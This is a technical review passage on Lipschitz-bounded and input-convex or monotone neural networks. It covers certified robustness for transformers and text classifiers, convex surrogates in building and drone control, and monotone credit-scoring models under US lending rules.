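Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, so the weight of token $j$ is proportional to $e^{-\|q_i-k_j\|^2}$, up to a scaling of the exponent. In the example with tokens at $t$, $R$ and $-R$, distant tokens now get almost no weight, and the slope at $t=0$ is at most about 1.65 for any $R$.

The repair requires the same matrix for queries and keys. Each token is then at distance zero from itself, so it gives a distant token exponentially less weight than itself. With different matrices, two tokens that are far apart can tie as the closest to a query, and a tiny change can shift the weight from one to the other.

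The constant still depends on the length of the text. For 1,000 tokens, one-dimensional vectors and weight norms of 1, the bound is about 19 in the maximum norm, which measures the largest single change, and about 590 in the Euclidean norm.

Kim and colleagues tested the new distance-based attention on predicting text character by character. With a fixed learning rate, the ordinary transformer reached its lowest test loss, 1.017, with eight layers and failed to train with more than ten. The distance-based version reached 1.008 with 12 layers. When they also divided each attention layer's output by the bound on its Lipschitz constant, the loss was 1.029 with 16 layers. With two layers, the three models' losses were 1.061, 1.168 and 1.246 respectively, so the constraint made each layer less useful, but adding layers largely made up for it. They wanted invertible layers and did not certify any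 predictions.

LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, replaces the other components too. According to Brau and colleagues, it uses scaled cosine similarity instead of the dot product, a normalization that only centres the vectors, and weighted residual connections. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that LipsFormer doesn't limit the weight matrices during training, so its Lipschitz constant isn't known in advance. They add that its official code sets a small term in a denominator to zero, which may rule out a finite bound.

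### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues limit the weights after every training step. Their networks average each layer's input and output instead of adding them, divide attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and use no layer normalization. They define the norm of a vector as the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and the norm of a text as the largest norm among its token vectors. If all token vectors and weight matrices have norms of at most 1, every layer is 1-Lipschitz.

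Most of their experiments use Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. Because of this maximum, ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, strictly limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, a matrix of norm $w$ has norm at most $w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$ after the next step. This bound equals $w$ when $w=1/\lambda$, so a norm that starts below $1/\lambda$ can never exceed it.

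Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion. Newhouse and colleagues also designed a *spectral soft cap*, which mainly shrinks the large ones. It applies the polynomial $x-\alpha x^3$ to the matrix, then $x+\alpha x^3$, and both act on each singular value separately. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 1 drops to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. The program chooses $\alpha$ at each step to cancel the largest increase that Muon's update can have caused, so the guarantee depends on the optimizer, as it does for LipNeXt.

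A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare, predicted 60% of held-out tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been tuned carefully. Results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

| Model | Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy |
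|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Hard cap on singular values | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| LipsFormer | No limit | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | No limit | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

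Matching the ordinary transformer took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. (The formula for the bound divides by one constant twice, apparently by a slip, but correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by only about 6%.)

Most of those 264 digits come from attention. If the network has 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, the parts other than attention contribute a factor of about $10^{13}$. Once weight norms exceed 1, the bound on the size of the token vectors grows from layer to layer, and the Lipschitz bound for attention grows with the square of that size.

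### Certification or stability

Even the bound of 10 is too large to certify a prediction. A model of this kind gives a score to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and an RMS change of 1 across all these scores can move a single score by $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$. Suppose the top token leads by 5 points, which makes it about 150 times as probable as the runner-up. The prediction is then certain to stay the same within a distance of

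$$\frac{5}{\sqrt2\cdot224\cdot10}\approx0.0016.$$

Replacing a token with one whose embedding is perpendicular changes the input by about 1.4, almost 900 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore covers no other text, unless two tokens have nearly identical embeddings. With a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$, the radius is about $10^{-266}$.

The true Lipschitz constants could be far smaller than the bounds. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so the network operates far from the worst case that the bound allows for. A tighter bound might show that the constant is smaller, but Newhouse and colleagues left that to future work.

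The models with limited weights trained stably without layer normalization and two other common safeguards, while the same architecture without weight limits diverged. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on small image classifiers without attention. Two of these had the same accuracy of about 45%, and the one with a Lipschitz bound of 15 withstood known attacks better than the one with a bound of 7,619.

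Research on these models has continued, for example in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). But in October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Counting character edits

Distances between embeddings are also hard to relate to the edits a person makes by typing. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) suggests using the *Levenshtein distance* instead, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

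Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built text classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant for this distance. Their method, LipsLev, covers convolutional networks that read one character at a time, add up the results over all positions and compute a score per class. For one convolutional layer, a single edit can change the gap between classes $y$ and $j$ by at most

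$$G=\|w_y-w_j\|\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{q}\|K_i\|\cdot M.$$

Here $M$ is the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater, so it covers inserted and deleted characters as well as replaced ones. The kernel has $q$ matrices $K_i$, and the formula adds up their norms because each character appears in $q$ neighbouring windows. The vectors $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the output weights for the two classes.

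During training, the program divides each layer by its constant, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. A text with a gap of 2.4 is then certified for two edits, meaning that no two insertions, deletions or replacements anywhere in the text can change its predicted class.

The table shows results in percent for four data sets, each with the norm that gave the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Data set | Clean accuracy | LipsLev, one edit | Exhaustive check, one edit | LipsLev, two edits | Known attack, two edits |
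|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.1 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of short texts) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.2 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

The Fake-News certificates are close to the best possible, although this result comes from only 50 texts. On the other data sets, the bound fails to certify many predictions that no single edit can change. An exhaustive check finds these predictions by running the network on every text one edit away, up to 85,686 variants for AG-News. The check took 29 seconds per text, compared with 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. Post-hoc verification is therefore slow but clearly better for one edit. With two edits, the number of variants reaches the billions, and only LipsLev produced a result.

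The constraint greatly reduces accuracy. On validation texts from SST-2, ordinary training reached 86% to 89% accuracy with no certified predictions, while the constrained networks reached 63% to 67% and certified 7% to 11%. A soft constraint did no better. With a moderate penalty on $G$, one network reached 79.7% accuracy but certified only 0.1%. With a strong penalty, another certified 55.7%, but it gave almost every text the same label and was no more accurate than always choosing the more common label.

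Abad Rocamora and colleagues see three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. First, most transformers use a tokenizer to group characters into tokens, and no Lipschitz constant is known for that step. Second, transformers without a tokenizer do poorly on character-level classification. Third, the known ways to bound the Lipschitz constant of attention use distances between vectors, and these bounds don't carry over easily to edits to text.

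Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it works with any classifier. *AdaptDel* (2025) describes a version for text that deletes tokens at random and takes a vote over the shortened copies. Suppose the method deletes each token with probability $p$, and an attacker makes $r$ token edits. With probability $p^r$, the method deletes every token the edits touched, and the original and edited texts leave the same shortened text. The probability of any class can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$, a bound that also appears in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

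With $p=0.9$, a class that wins 95% of the votes keeps at least 54% after five edits, so it still wins. But the classifier has to classify texts with 90% of their tokens missing, and the certificate is only probabilistic, as it is for images.

### What a language model could usefully guarantee

Of the three properties, only the Lipschitz property carries over easily to text, since it only requires a distance between inputs. Monotonicity has no obvious meaning for text because there is no agreed way to rank one prompt above another, as a bank can rank 16 on-time payments above 14. Convexity requires averaging inputs, and the average of two sentences isn't a sentence.

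Edit distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning, however. "The patient is now allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one character. A model certified for one edit at either sentence must give both the same answer, so it will answer a question about the allergy incorrectly for one of them. Conversely, two paraphrases can be 50 edits apart and still require the same answer, but a certificate for one or two edits doesn't ensure that the model gives it.

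Edit certificates suit tasks where a few typing errors should never matter, such as sorting news by topic. Short texts are a problem even in these tasks, because changing one character can change much of their meaning. In the experiments on AG-News and SST-2, the certified texts were longer on average than the others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that an edit changes the meaning of a long text less. Their networks also add up evidence over all positions, which may give longer texts larger gaps.

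Removing certain differences from a text before the model reads it guarantees exactly that they can't affect the prediction, with no need for a Lipschitz bound. LipsLev's classifiers, for example, convert all capital letters to lower case, so no change of case can affect their predictions. The same method would work for a transformer of any size, provided the difference is irrelevant. Case is sometimes relevant, since lower-casing makes "US" and "us" the same word.

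## Control experiments with convex and Lipschitz-bounded models

A controller can use a trained network as a model of the building or machine it controls. It tests many possible actions on the network and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Convexity makes that search easier, and a Lipschitz bound limits how abruptly the predictions can change. Researchers have tested convex models in simulated buildings and in one real apartment, and a Lipschitz-bounded model on a drone.

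### Why a planner wants a convex surrogate

Suppose a search stops at an action $u$ that is at least as good as every nearby action, but another action $v$ further away costs less. If the model $f$ is convex, then for every $\lambda$ above 0 and up to 1,

$$f\big((1-\lambda)u+\lambda v\big)\le(1-\lambda)f(u)+\lambda f(v)<f(u).$$

When $\lambda$ is small enough, the action on the left is as close to $u$ as we like but has a lower objective value, which contradicts the assumption that $u$ is a local minimum. Every local minimum of a convex function is therefore a global one.

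It is only the minimum of the model, however. Let $c$ be the true cost, and suppose the model is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\hat u$ is the best action according to the model and $u^*$ the truly best one, then

$$c(\hat u)\le f(\hat u)+\varepsilon\le f(u^*)+\varepsilon\le c(u^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

Convexity helps with the middle step because it lets the planner find the model's global minimum. $\varepsilon$ depends on how well the model fits the building, and it can be large if the true cost is not convex.

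In some planning problems, the right curvature is a requirement in itself. Deschatre and Warin explain that in gas storage, the estimated value of the stock should be concave, so that each additional unit of gas is worth less than the one before.

### From a trained network to a linear program

Suppose a heating model predicts the cost

$$f(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)+0.5u$$

for a power $u$ between 0 and 2. The first term is the discomfort of a cold room, and the second is the price of fuel. The planner replaces the ReLU with a new variable $z$ and two inequalities:

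$$\text{minimize } z+0.5u\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge1-u,\quad z\ge0,\quad 0\le u\le2.$$

This is a linear program because its objective and constraints are linear. The constraints allow values of $z$ that the network would never compute, such as $z=5$ at $u=1$. But a larger $z$ increases the objective, so at the minimum $z$ is as small as the inequalities allow, which is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)$. The solution is $u=1$ and $z=0$, with an objective value of 0.5. No lower value is possible, because adding half of each inequality for $z$ gives $z\ge\frac12(1-u)$, and therefore $z+0.5u\ge0.5$.

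The same replacement works for any input-convex ReLU network whose output layer has no activation. In each hidden layer, the program requires

$$z_{i+1}\ge W_iz_i+V_ix+b_i,\qquad z_{i+1}\ge0,$$

and it minimizes the output. Fix an input $x$ and let $\bar z_i$ be the values that the network actually computes. In the first layer, the two inequalities force $z_1\ge\bar z_1$. If $z_i\ge\bar z_i$ in some layer, then $W_iz_i\ge W_i\bar z_i$, because no entry of $W_i$ is negative, and so $z_{i+1}\ge\bar z_{i+1}$. The program's output can therefore never be lower than the network's. It can be equal, because the network's own values satisfy all the inequalities. Minimizing over $x$ as well then gives the true minimum of the network.

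The linear program is most useful when the network is one part of a larger planning problem, because a standard solver can then handle the whole problem at once.

With an unrestricted network, the argument fails at the first negative weight. In the toy credit score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, a solver looking for the lowest score could make the variable for the second ReLU as large as it liked, and the score would fall without limit. The usual remedy is a switch $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the second ReLU becomes

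$$z-s=x-1,\qquad 0\le z\le\delta,\qquad 0\le s\le1-\delta.$$

If $\delta=1$, then $s=0$ and $z=x-1$. If $\delta=0$, then $z=0$. Each ReLU needs its own switch, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program.

Solvers usually start by letting the switches take fractional values, which gives a quick lower bound on the cost. For ordinary networks this bound can be poor. At $x=1$, the choice $\delta=\frac12$ allows $z=\frac12$, so the toy score appears to be 0 when it is 1. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* proves that fractional switches cause no such error if the network is input-convex and the planner minimizes its output. In a small test, the paper compares a convex and an ordinary network, each with two layers of four units, fitted to $x^2$ between $-2$ and 2. The bound for the convex network equalled its output at every point tested, while the bound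 for the ordinary network was clearly too low.

### Limits on the output

A planner often has to keep a prediction within limits, and the direction of a limit affects whether the allowed inputs form a convex set. In the heating example, $f(u)\le0.8$ allows the interval from 0.4 to 1.6, which is convex. The other two requirements allow sets that are not convex. $f(u)\ge0.8$ allows two separate pieces, $u\le0.4$ and $u\ge1.6$, and $f(u)=0.8$ allows only the points 0.4 and 1.6.

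The linear program no longer works for these last two requirements. It would accept $u=1$ with $z=0.3$ and give an output of 0.8, although the network's output at $u=1$ is 0.5. If a convex network predicts the temperature of a room, the planner can therefore require that the room get no warmer than 25°C, as cooling needs, but it can't in general require that the room get no colder than 20°C, as heating needs.

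*Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* fixes this by also bounding the output from above. Since $f$ is convex and $f(0)=f(2)=1$, the program can require an output of at most 1, which still permits the false value of 0.8 at $u=1$. The algorithm then splits the range of $u$ into the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. In this example, $f$ is a straight line on each interval, so the upper and lower bounds coincide and the program is exact.

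To compute the upper bound for a network with $n$ inputs, the network must be evaluated at all $2^n$ corners of a box, which is more than a million evaluations for 20 inputs. The number of switches in the standard method grows with the number of ReLUs, so the new method is best suited to large networks with few inputs. In three case studies, on food aid, oil-well routing and wine blending, the paper reports that convex networks were as accurate as ordinary ones and faster to optimize.

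### Planning several steps ahead

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans over a horizon of several seconds or hours. At each step, the controller measures the current state, computes the best sequence of actions, carries out only the first and then starts again. To predict the effect of the second action in a sequence, it feeds the state predicted after the first action back into the model.

*Input Convex Neural Networks for Building MPC* (Bünning, Schalbetter and colleagues, 2020) requires the direct weights to be non-negative too, because a direct weight of $-1$ in the second step would turn a first prediction of $x_0^2+u_0^2$ into a concave function.

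The same restriction would prevent a model from learning that more cooling lowers the temperature. Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, avoid this by giving the network both $u$ and $v=-u$ as inputs. For example,

$$|u|=v+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$$

has only positive weights but decreases in $u$ when $u$ is negative. The trick doesn't work for predicted states, because the negative of a convex prediction is concave. The model must therefore stay monotone in the state.

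This restriction is reasonable for a room, since a warmer room now usually means a warmer room in an hour. It doesn't suit a weight on a spring, because the spring pulls back harder the further out the weight is, so a higher position leads to a lower velocity. Chen and colleagues expect the restriction to do little harm because their model also receives several earlier states.

Bünning and colleagues compared their networks with the less restricted ones of Amos and colleagues on a year of data from a Swiss apartment. The less restricted networks had a lower median error when predicting both one hour and six hours ahead. This surprised Bünning and colleagues, because temperatures in buildings are mostly monotone. They suggest that the restriction made it harder to learn how sunlight and the presence of people vary over the day.

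### Simulated buildings and robots

Chen and colleagues simulated a 12-storey office building with EnergyPlus, a program for modelling energy use in buildings. Their controller chose 16 settings every ten minutes and planned six hours ahead. It used a convex version of a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. They compared this network with an ordinary recurrent network and with a linear model that treats the building as a circuit of resistors and capacitors. They trained all three models on ten months of simulated data.

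| Model | Prediction error on two further months | Reduction in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Convex recurrent network | 0.054 | 23.25% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.051 | 11.73% |
| Linear circuit model | 0.240 | 4.07% |

The ordinary network predicted slightly better but saved only half as much energy. Both planners used gradients, and the ordinary network's settings jumped up and down from one step to the next, so its planner probably got stuck in poor local minima. The comparison with the linear model is harder to judge because, as Bünning and colleagues later pointed out, Chen and colleagues do not discuss how complex that model was or how they trained it.

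The proof of global optimality doesn't fully cover this experiment. The temperature had to stay between 19 and 24°C, and requiring a convex prediction to stay above a lower limit is not a convex constraint, although Chen and colleagues treat the whole problem as convex. The convex model may still have been much easier to search.

Convex models also controlled four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The competing method trained an ordinary network, tried 100 random sequences of actions on it and chose the best. The convex model earned higher rewards on all four tasks, and for the swimming robot it took a fifth of the time. Its method also searched for actions using gradients instead of random sampling, which might explain part of the gain.

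Convexity is also doubtful here. Chen and colleagues require that the cost never fall when a predicted state rises. If the robot is rewarded for speed, its cost falls as its speed rises, which violates this condition unless the network predicts speed with the opposite sign.

### Voltage limits in power grids

Grid operators need both an upper and a lower limit, because voltage has to stay within a band. *Input Convex Neural Network-Assisted Optimal Power Flow in Distribution Networks* (2024) gets around the problem by changing what the network predicts. Instead of the voltage $V$, it learns the distance from the middle of the band:

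$$\left|V-\frac{V_{\min}+V_{\max}}{2}\right|.$$

For a band from 0.95 to 1.05, a single upper limit of 0.05 on this distance covers both ends. The distance is convex if the voltage is approximately linear in the controls. If the voltage curves strongly, the distance may not be convex, and the network can then only approximate it. A plan whose predicted distance is within the limit could therefore still exceed the limit in practice.

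*Input Convex Neural Networks for Optimal Voltage Regulation* (2020) applies convex networks to a related task, regulating voltage in a power grid. The planner adjusts reactive power within the capacity of the equipment. Reactive power flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work, but it affects the voltage.

### A real apartment

Bünning and colleagues tested their convex networks in an occupied apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland. They ran two five-day cooling experiments in two bedrooms. The temperature was supposed to stay between 22°C and 25°C by day and between 22°C and 23°C at night. The networks were small, with four layers of eight or nine units. The controller planned seven hours ahead and computed each plan in less than ten seconds on a laptop.

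The controller kept the rooms within the limits most of the time. Two problems occurred that no property of the model could have prevented. On one day of the first experiment, the blinds opened automatically because of strong wind, and the sun heated the room faster than the cooling system could cool it at full power. The connection to the valves also failed several times, and the ordinary thermostat took over.

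One network was convex in all its inputs, and the other only in those that depended on the controller's actions. The partially convex network met the stricter limit at 10 p.m. every night, while the fully convex one tended to cool the room more than necessary. Because the rooms and days differed, Bünning and colleagues treat this as an indication, not proof, that the extra flexibility helps.

They also claimed that lower temperature limits keep the problem convex, because their networks never decrease. This is true for a single action but not for two. For example, the function

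$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2-0.5)$$

is convex and non-decreasing. It equals 0.5 at $(1,0)$ and at $(0,1)$ but 0 halfway between them, so the actions with a value of at least 0.5 do not form a convex set. In a later paper they dropped the general claim, and they ran no heating experiments with convex networks for this reason.

### The linear model that did better

That later paper, Bünning, Huber and colleagues (2021), *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods*, compares three models over 156 days of experiments in the same two bedrooms. One was the convex network. Another was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, with a linear model at the end of each branch. The third was a linear model based on the physics of heat:

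$$T_{k+1}=\theta_1T_k+\theta_2T_k^{\text{out}}+\theta_3T_k^{\text{next}}+\theta_4q_k+\text{solar gain}.$$

Here $T_k$ is the room temperature at step $k$, $T_k^{\text{out}}$ and $T_k^{\text{next}}$ are the temperatures outdoors and in the neighbouring room, and $q_k$ is the heating or cooling. The solar gain has a separate coefficient for each of nine periods of the day, because the angle at which the sun reaches the windows changes. The full model also uses the values from three earlier steps. A linear function is both convex and concave, so the planner can impose both lower and upper temperature limits.

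| Model | Fitted parameters | Time to compute a plan | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed linear model | 52 | 0.2 s | 36 MB |
| Random forest with linear models | About 270 | 1.5 s | 68 MB |
| Partially input-convex network | About 1,000 | 3.0 s | 158 MB |

The linear model also had the lowest median error for one-hour predictions, whatever the amount of training data. The convex network did poorly with only one or two weeks of data and improved markedly after four. With more data it reached the same median error as the random forest, but the linear model's error was still much lower. Bünning and colleagues conclude that the extra flexibility of the machine-learning models brought no benefit in this apartment.

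The difference in speed is partly due to the software. For the convex network, the experiments used a general solver that had to approximate gradients. Because the objective was quadratic, cooling with only an upper limit could have used the same type of fast solver as the linear model, with each ReLU replaced by two inequalities.

All three controllers behaved reasonably. In a cooling test run in both bedrooms at once, the convex network was more conservative than the linear model. On one day it cooled a room that was already fairly cool, and the temperature dropped slightly below the lower limit, while the linear model let the other room get slightly too warm.

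Compared with the apartment's thermostat, predictive control saved an estimated 33% and 26% of the heating energy in the two bedrooms, and 32% and 49% of the cooling energy. These figures combine all the models, because each ran for too few days to estimate its savings separately. The heating figures include no days with a convex network. Part of the saving came from letting the temperature drift when the comfort limits were looser, which the thermostat did not do.

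Bünning and colleagues also fitted the linear model with and without requiring all its coefficients to be non-negative, a constraint that makes the model monotone in every input. The constraint lowered the median error and the amount of data the model needed. The credit-scoring experiments lacked such a comparison across sample sizes, though this one used a linear model rather than a network. The constraint was also known to be true, since the physics of heat implies positive coefficients for short time steps.

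### Newer convex models

Recent work has made convex models faster and used them for more tasks. A recurrent network has to compute time steps one after another, which is slow when a planner evaluates it repeatedly. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) proposes an input-convex transformer instead, for buildings that shift their energy use to suit the grid. The paper acknowledges that keeping the model convex over several steps further restricts what it can express. *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations* (2026) extends this work to groups of buildings and lists earlier uses in power generation and in chiller and pump systems. *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (October 2026) applies embedded convex networks to road traffic. For buildings,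 the result from Dübendorf makes a physics-informed linear model the natural baseline for any of these designs.

### Neural Lander

When a drone nears the ground, the air from its rotors pushes back and adds lift, which makes a precise landing difficult. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to predict this aerodynamic force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and rotor commands. The main training data came from a single flight of about six minutes by an expert pilot. Spectral normalization kept the network's Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen value $L$.

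The controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it wants the rotors to produce. But the prediction depends on the rotor command $u$, which is what the controller is trying to compute. It therefore starts from the previous command and repeats

$$u_k=B^{-1}\big(d-\hat f(u_{k-1})\big),$$

where, in simplified form, $d$ is the desired force, $\hat f$ is the network and $B$ converts rotor commands into forces. For any two commands $u$ and $u'$, one round changes the distance between them to at most

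$$\|B^{-1}\|\,L\,\|u-u'\|.$$

If $\|B^{-1}\|L<1$, each round brings successive commands closer together, and they converge to a single solution. For instance, repeating $u\leftarrow10-0.5u$ from $u=10$ gives 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.875, which approach $6\frac23$. If 0.5 is replaced by 2, the values are $-10$, 30 and $-50$, and they do not converge.

The Lipschitz bound appears again in the proof of stability. Let $s$ be the tracking error, a combination of the errors in velocity and position, and let $m$ be the drone's mass and $\kappa$ the smallest feedback gain. Shi and colleagues assume that the command changes by at most $\rho\|s\|$ in one step and that the network's prediction is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The controller uses a prediction based on the previous command, which adds an error of at most $L\rho\|s\|$. This gives

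$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\frac m2\|s\|^2\Big)\le-(\kappa-L\rho)\|s\|^2+\varepsilon\|s\|.$$

If $\kappa>L\rho$, the right side is negative whenever $\|s\|$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\kappa-L\rho)$, so the tracking error shrinks until it reaches that level. With invented values of $\kappa=5$, $L\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the limit is 0.05.

Spectral normalization bounds the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ but not its prediction error $\varepsilon$. A network that always predicts zero has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and also satisfies the theorem, with an $\varepsilon$ as large as the strongest aerodynamic force. The bound on $L$ limits only how fast the network's prediction changes between training points, and the true force may change faster. How close the drone gets to its target therefore depends on how accurate the model is, which Shi and colleagues could only test in flight.

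Shi and colleagues flew a 1.47 kg drone and used the same controller without the network as the baseline. In landings, the network reduced the height error from 0.13 m to 0 and sideways drift by up to 90%. The zero error means that the drone reached the ground, which the baseline struggled to do, not that the predicted force was exact. In a harder test, the drone flew an elliptical path that passed close above a table and over its edge. They trained a new network for this on flights near the table, and the height error fell from 0.153 m to 0.027 m.

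Replacing the network with a linear model reduced the height error, but the drone still did not land. Without spectral normalization, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash. Shi and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether another way of smoothing the network would have prevented it. For descents at 1 to 2 metres per second, faster than any in the training data, the normalized network's predictions were much smoother than those of the network without normalization.

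## Deployed systems in credit, ranking and particle physics

Credit-scoring models, ranking systems and particle-detector filters must run for years on whatever inputs arrive, unlike a drone landing experiment, which lasts seconds under conditions the researchers choose. If an organization keeps a constrained network in such a role, the network is evidently accurate, fast and manageable enough to use, but that doesn't show what the constraint contributes. Measuring its contribution requires running an unconstrained network on the same inputs and counting how often it violates the constraint. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, and physicists at CERN have compared the two kinds of network only on simulated data.

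### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. In August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, required lenders to disclose the principal reasons, which "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It set no fixed number of reasons but advised that more than four were unlikely to help the applicant.

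The commentary also suggests ways to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In one, the lender names the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

Suppose the bank's score is the sum of one curve per input, and the curve for years of on-time payment gives 0 points at zero years, 1 at one year and 0 at two. An applicant with two years gets 0 points, while applicants who just passed average 0.8. If this is her largest shortfall, the bank has to name on-time payments as a reason. She will probably conclude that her record is too short, although she lost the point because it was longer than one year.

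With a monotone curve $f_1$, her conclusion would be right. If she scores below the average on this factor, at least one of the applicants who just passed scored higher than she did. Let $x$ be her number of years and $y$ that applicant's. Since $x\ge y$ would imply $f_1(x)\ge f_1(y)$, it follows that

$$f_1(x)<f_1(y)\;\Rightarrow\;x<y.$$

Her record really is shorter, and extending it to $y$ years would earn her the same points.

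But the rules don't require this. According to the CFPB, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The lender must also disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A bank could therefore use the toy score and still send a valid notice. Monotonicity makes the notice easier to understand and defend.

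A network whose inputs interact has no separate score for each factor. The bank could replace one input at a time with a typical value for applicants who just passed, and record how much the score rises. If the network is monotone, replacing an input with a better value cannot lower the score. But the size of each rise depends on the other inputs, so monotonicity doesn't determine which reasons are the principal ones. Under the commentary, the bank may use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the methods described there.

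In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular about credit refusals based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's position was that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the commentary still required accurate reasons in August 2026, with no exception for complicated models.

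### Bank supervisors and model risk

Bank supervisors also care about how a lender tests its models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which would include a credit-scoring network.

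The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", so it can't require a bank to use a monotone model. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models.

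A monotone architecture can still make a bank's own validation easier. The Federal Reserve recommends critically reviewing a model's design and assumptions, and suggests that measures of interpretability may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. If a network has non-negative weights, a reviewer can confirm that it is monotone by checking the weights.

This doesn't work if the bank buys the model from a vendor that keeps the weights secret. The guidance says that banks may not receive a vendor's code or methodology, but still expects them to understand and validate the product. The bank can test the model on pairs of applicants, which may reveal a violation but can't prove that none exists.

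### FICO's account of its networks

FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, has published a two-part article on monotone networks, *Trusted AI*. In the first part, FICO writes that banks often have to show a regulator that a model is "palatable", meaning its behaviour is reasonable and acceptable. This is the company's description of regulatory practice, and it goes further than the official texts above. Lenders have traditionally used scorecards, in which the designer can see and control how each input affects the score. FICO claims that its neural networks predict at least as well as the most carefully built scorecards and can be developed up to 40 times faster, but it provides no data to support either claim.

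FICO makes a network easier to explain by limiting each hidden unit to one or two inputs, so that an analyst can inspect every learned relationship separately. The second part of FICO's *Trusted AI* explains how the company makes the whole network monotone. Each node has a *polarity*. The output's polarity is $+1$, and the user gives each input $+1$ if the score should rise with it, $-1$ if the score should fall, and 0 if the input's effect is unconstrained. The program assigns polarities to the hidden nodes and re-estimates them after every training iteration. Weights must be positive between nodes of the same polarity and negative between nodes of opposite polarity.

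To see why this works, let $p_i$, $p_h$ and $p_o$ be the polarities of an input, a hidden node and the output, each equal to $1$ or $-1$. The signs of the two weights along the path multiply to

$$(p_ip_h)(p_hp_o)=p_ip_h^2p_o=p_ip_o=p_i.$$

Every path from the input to the output therefore has the sign the user chose, whatever the polarity of the hidden node. In FICO's example, the ratio of payment to balance reaches a hidden node through a weight of $-2.2$, and that node reaches the output through a weight of $-1.7$. Each negative weight reverses the direction of the effect, so the score rises with the ratio.

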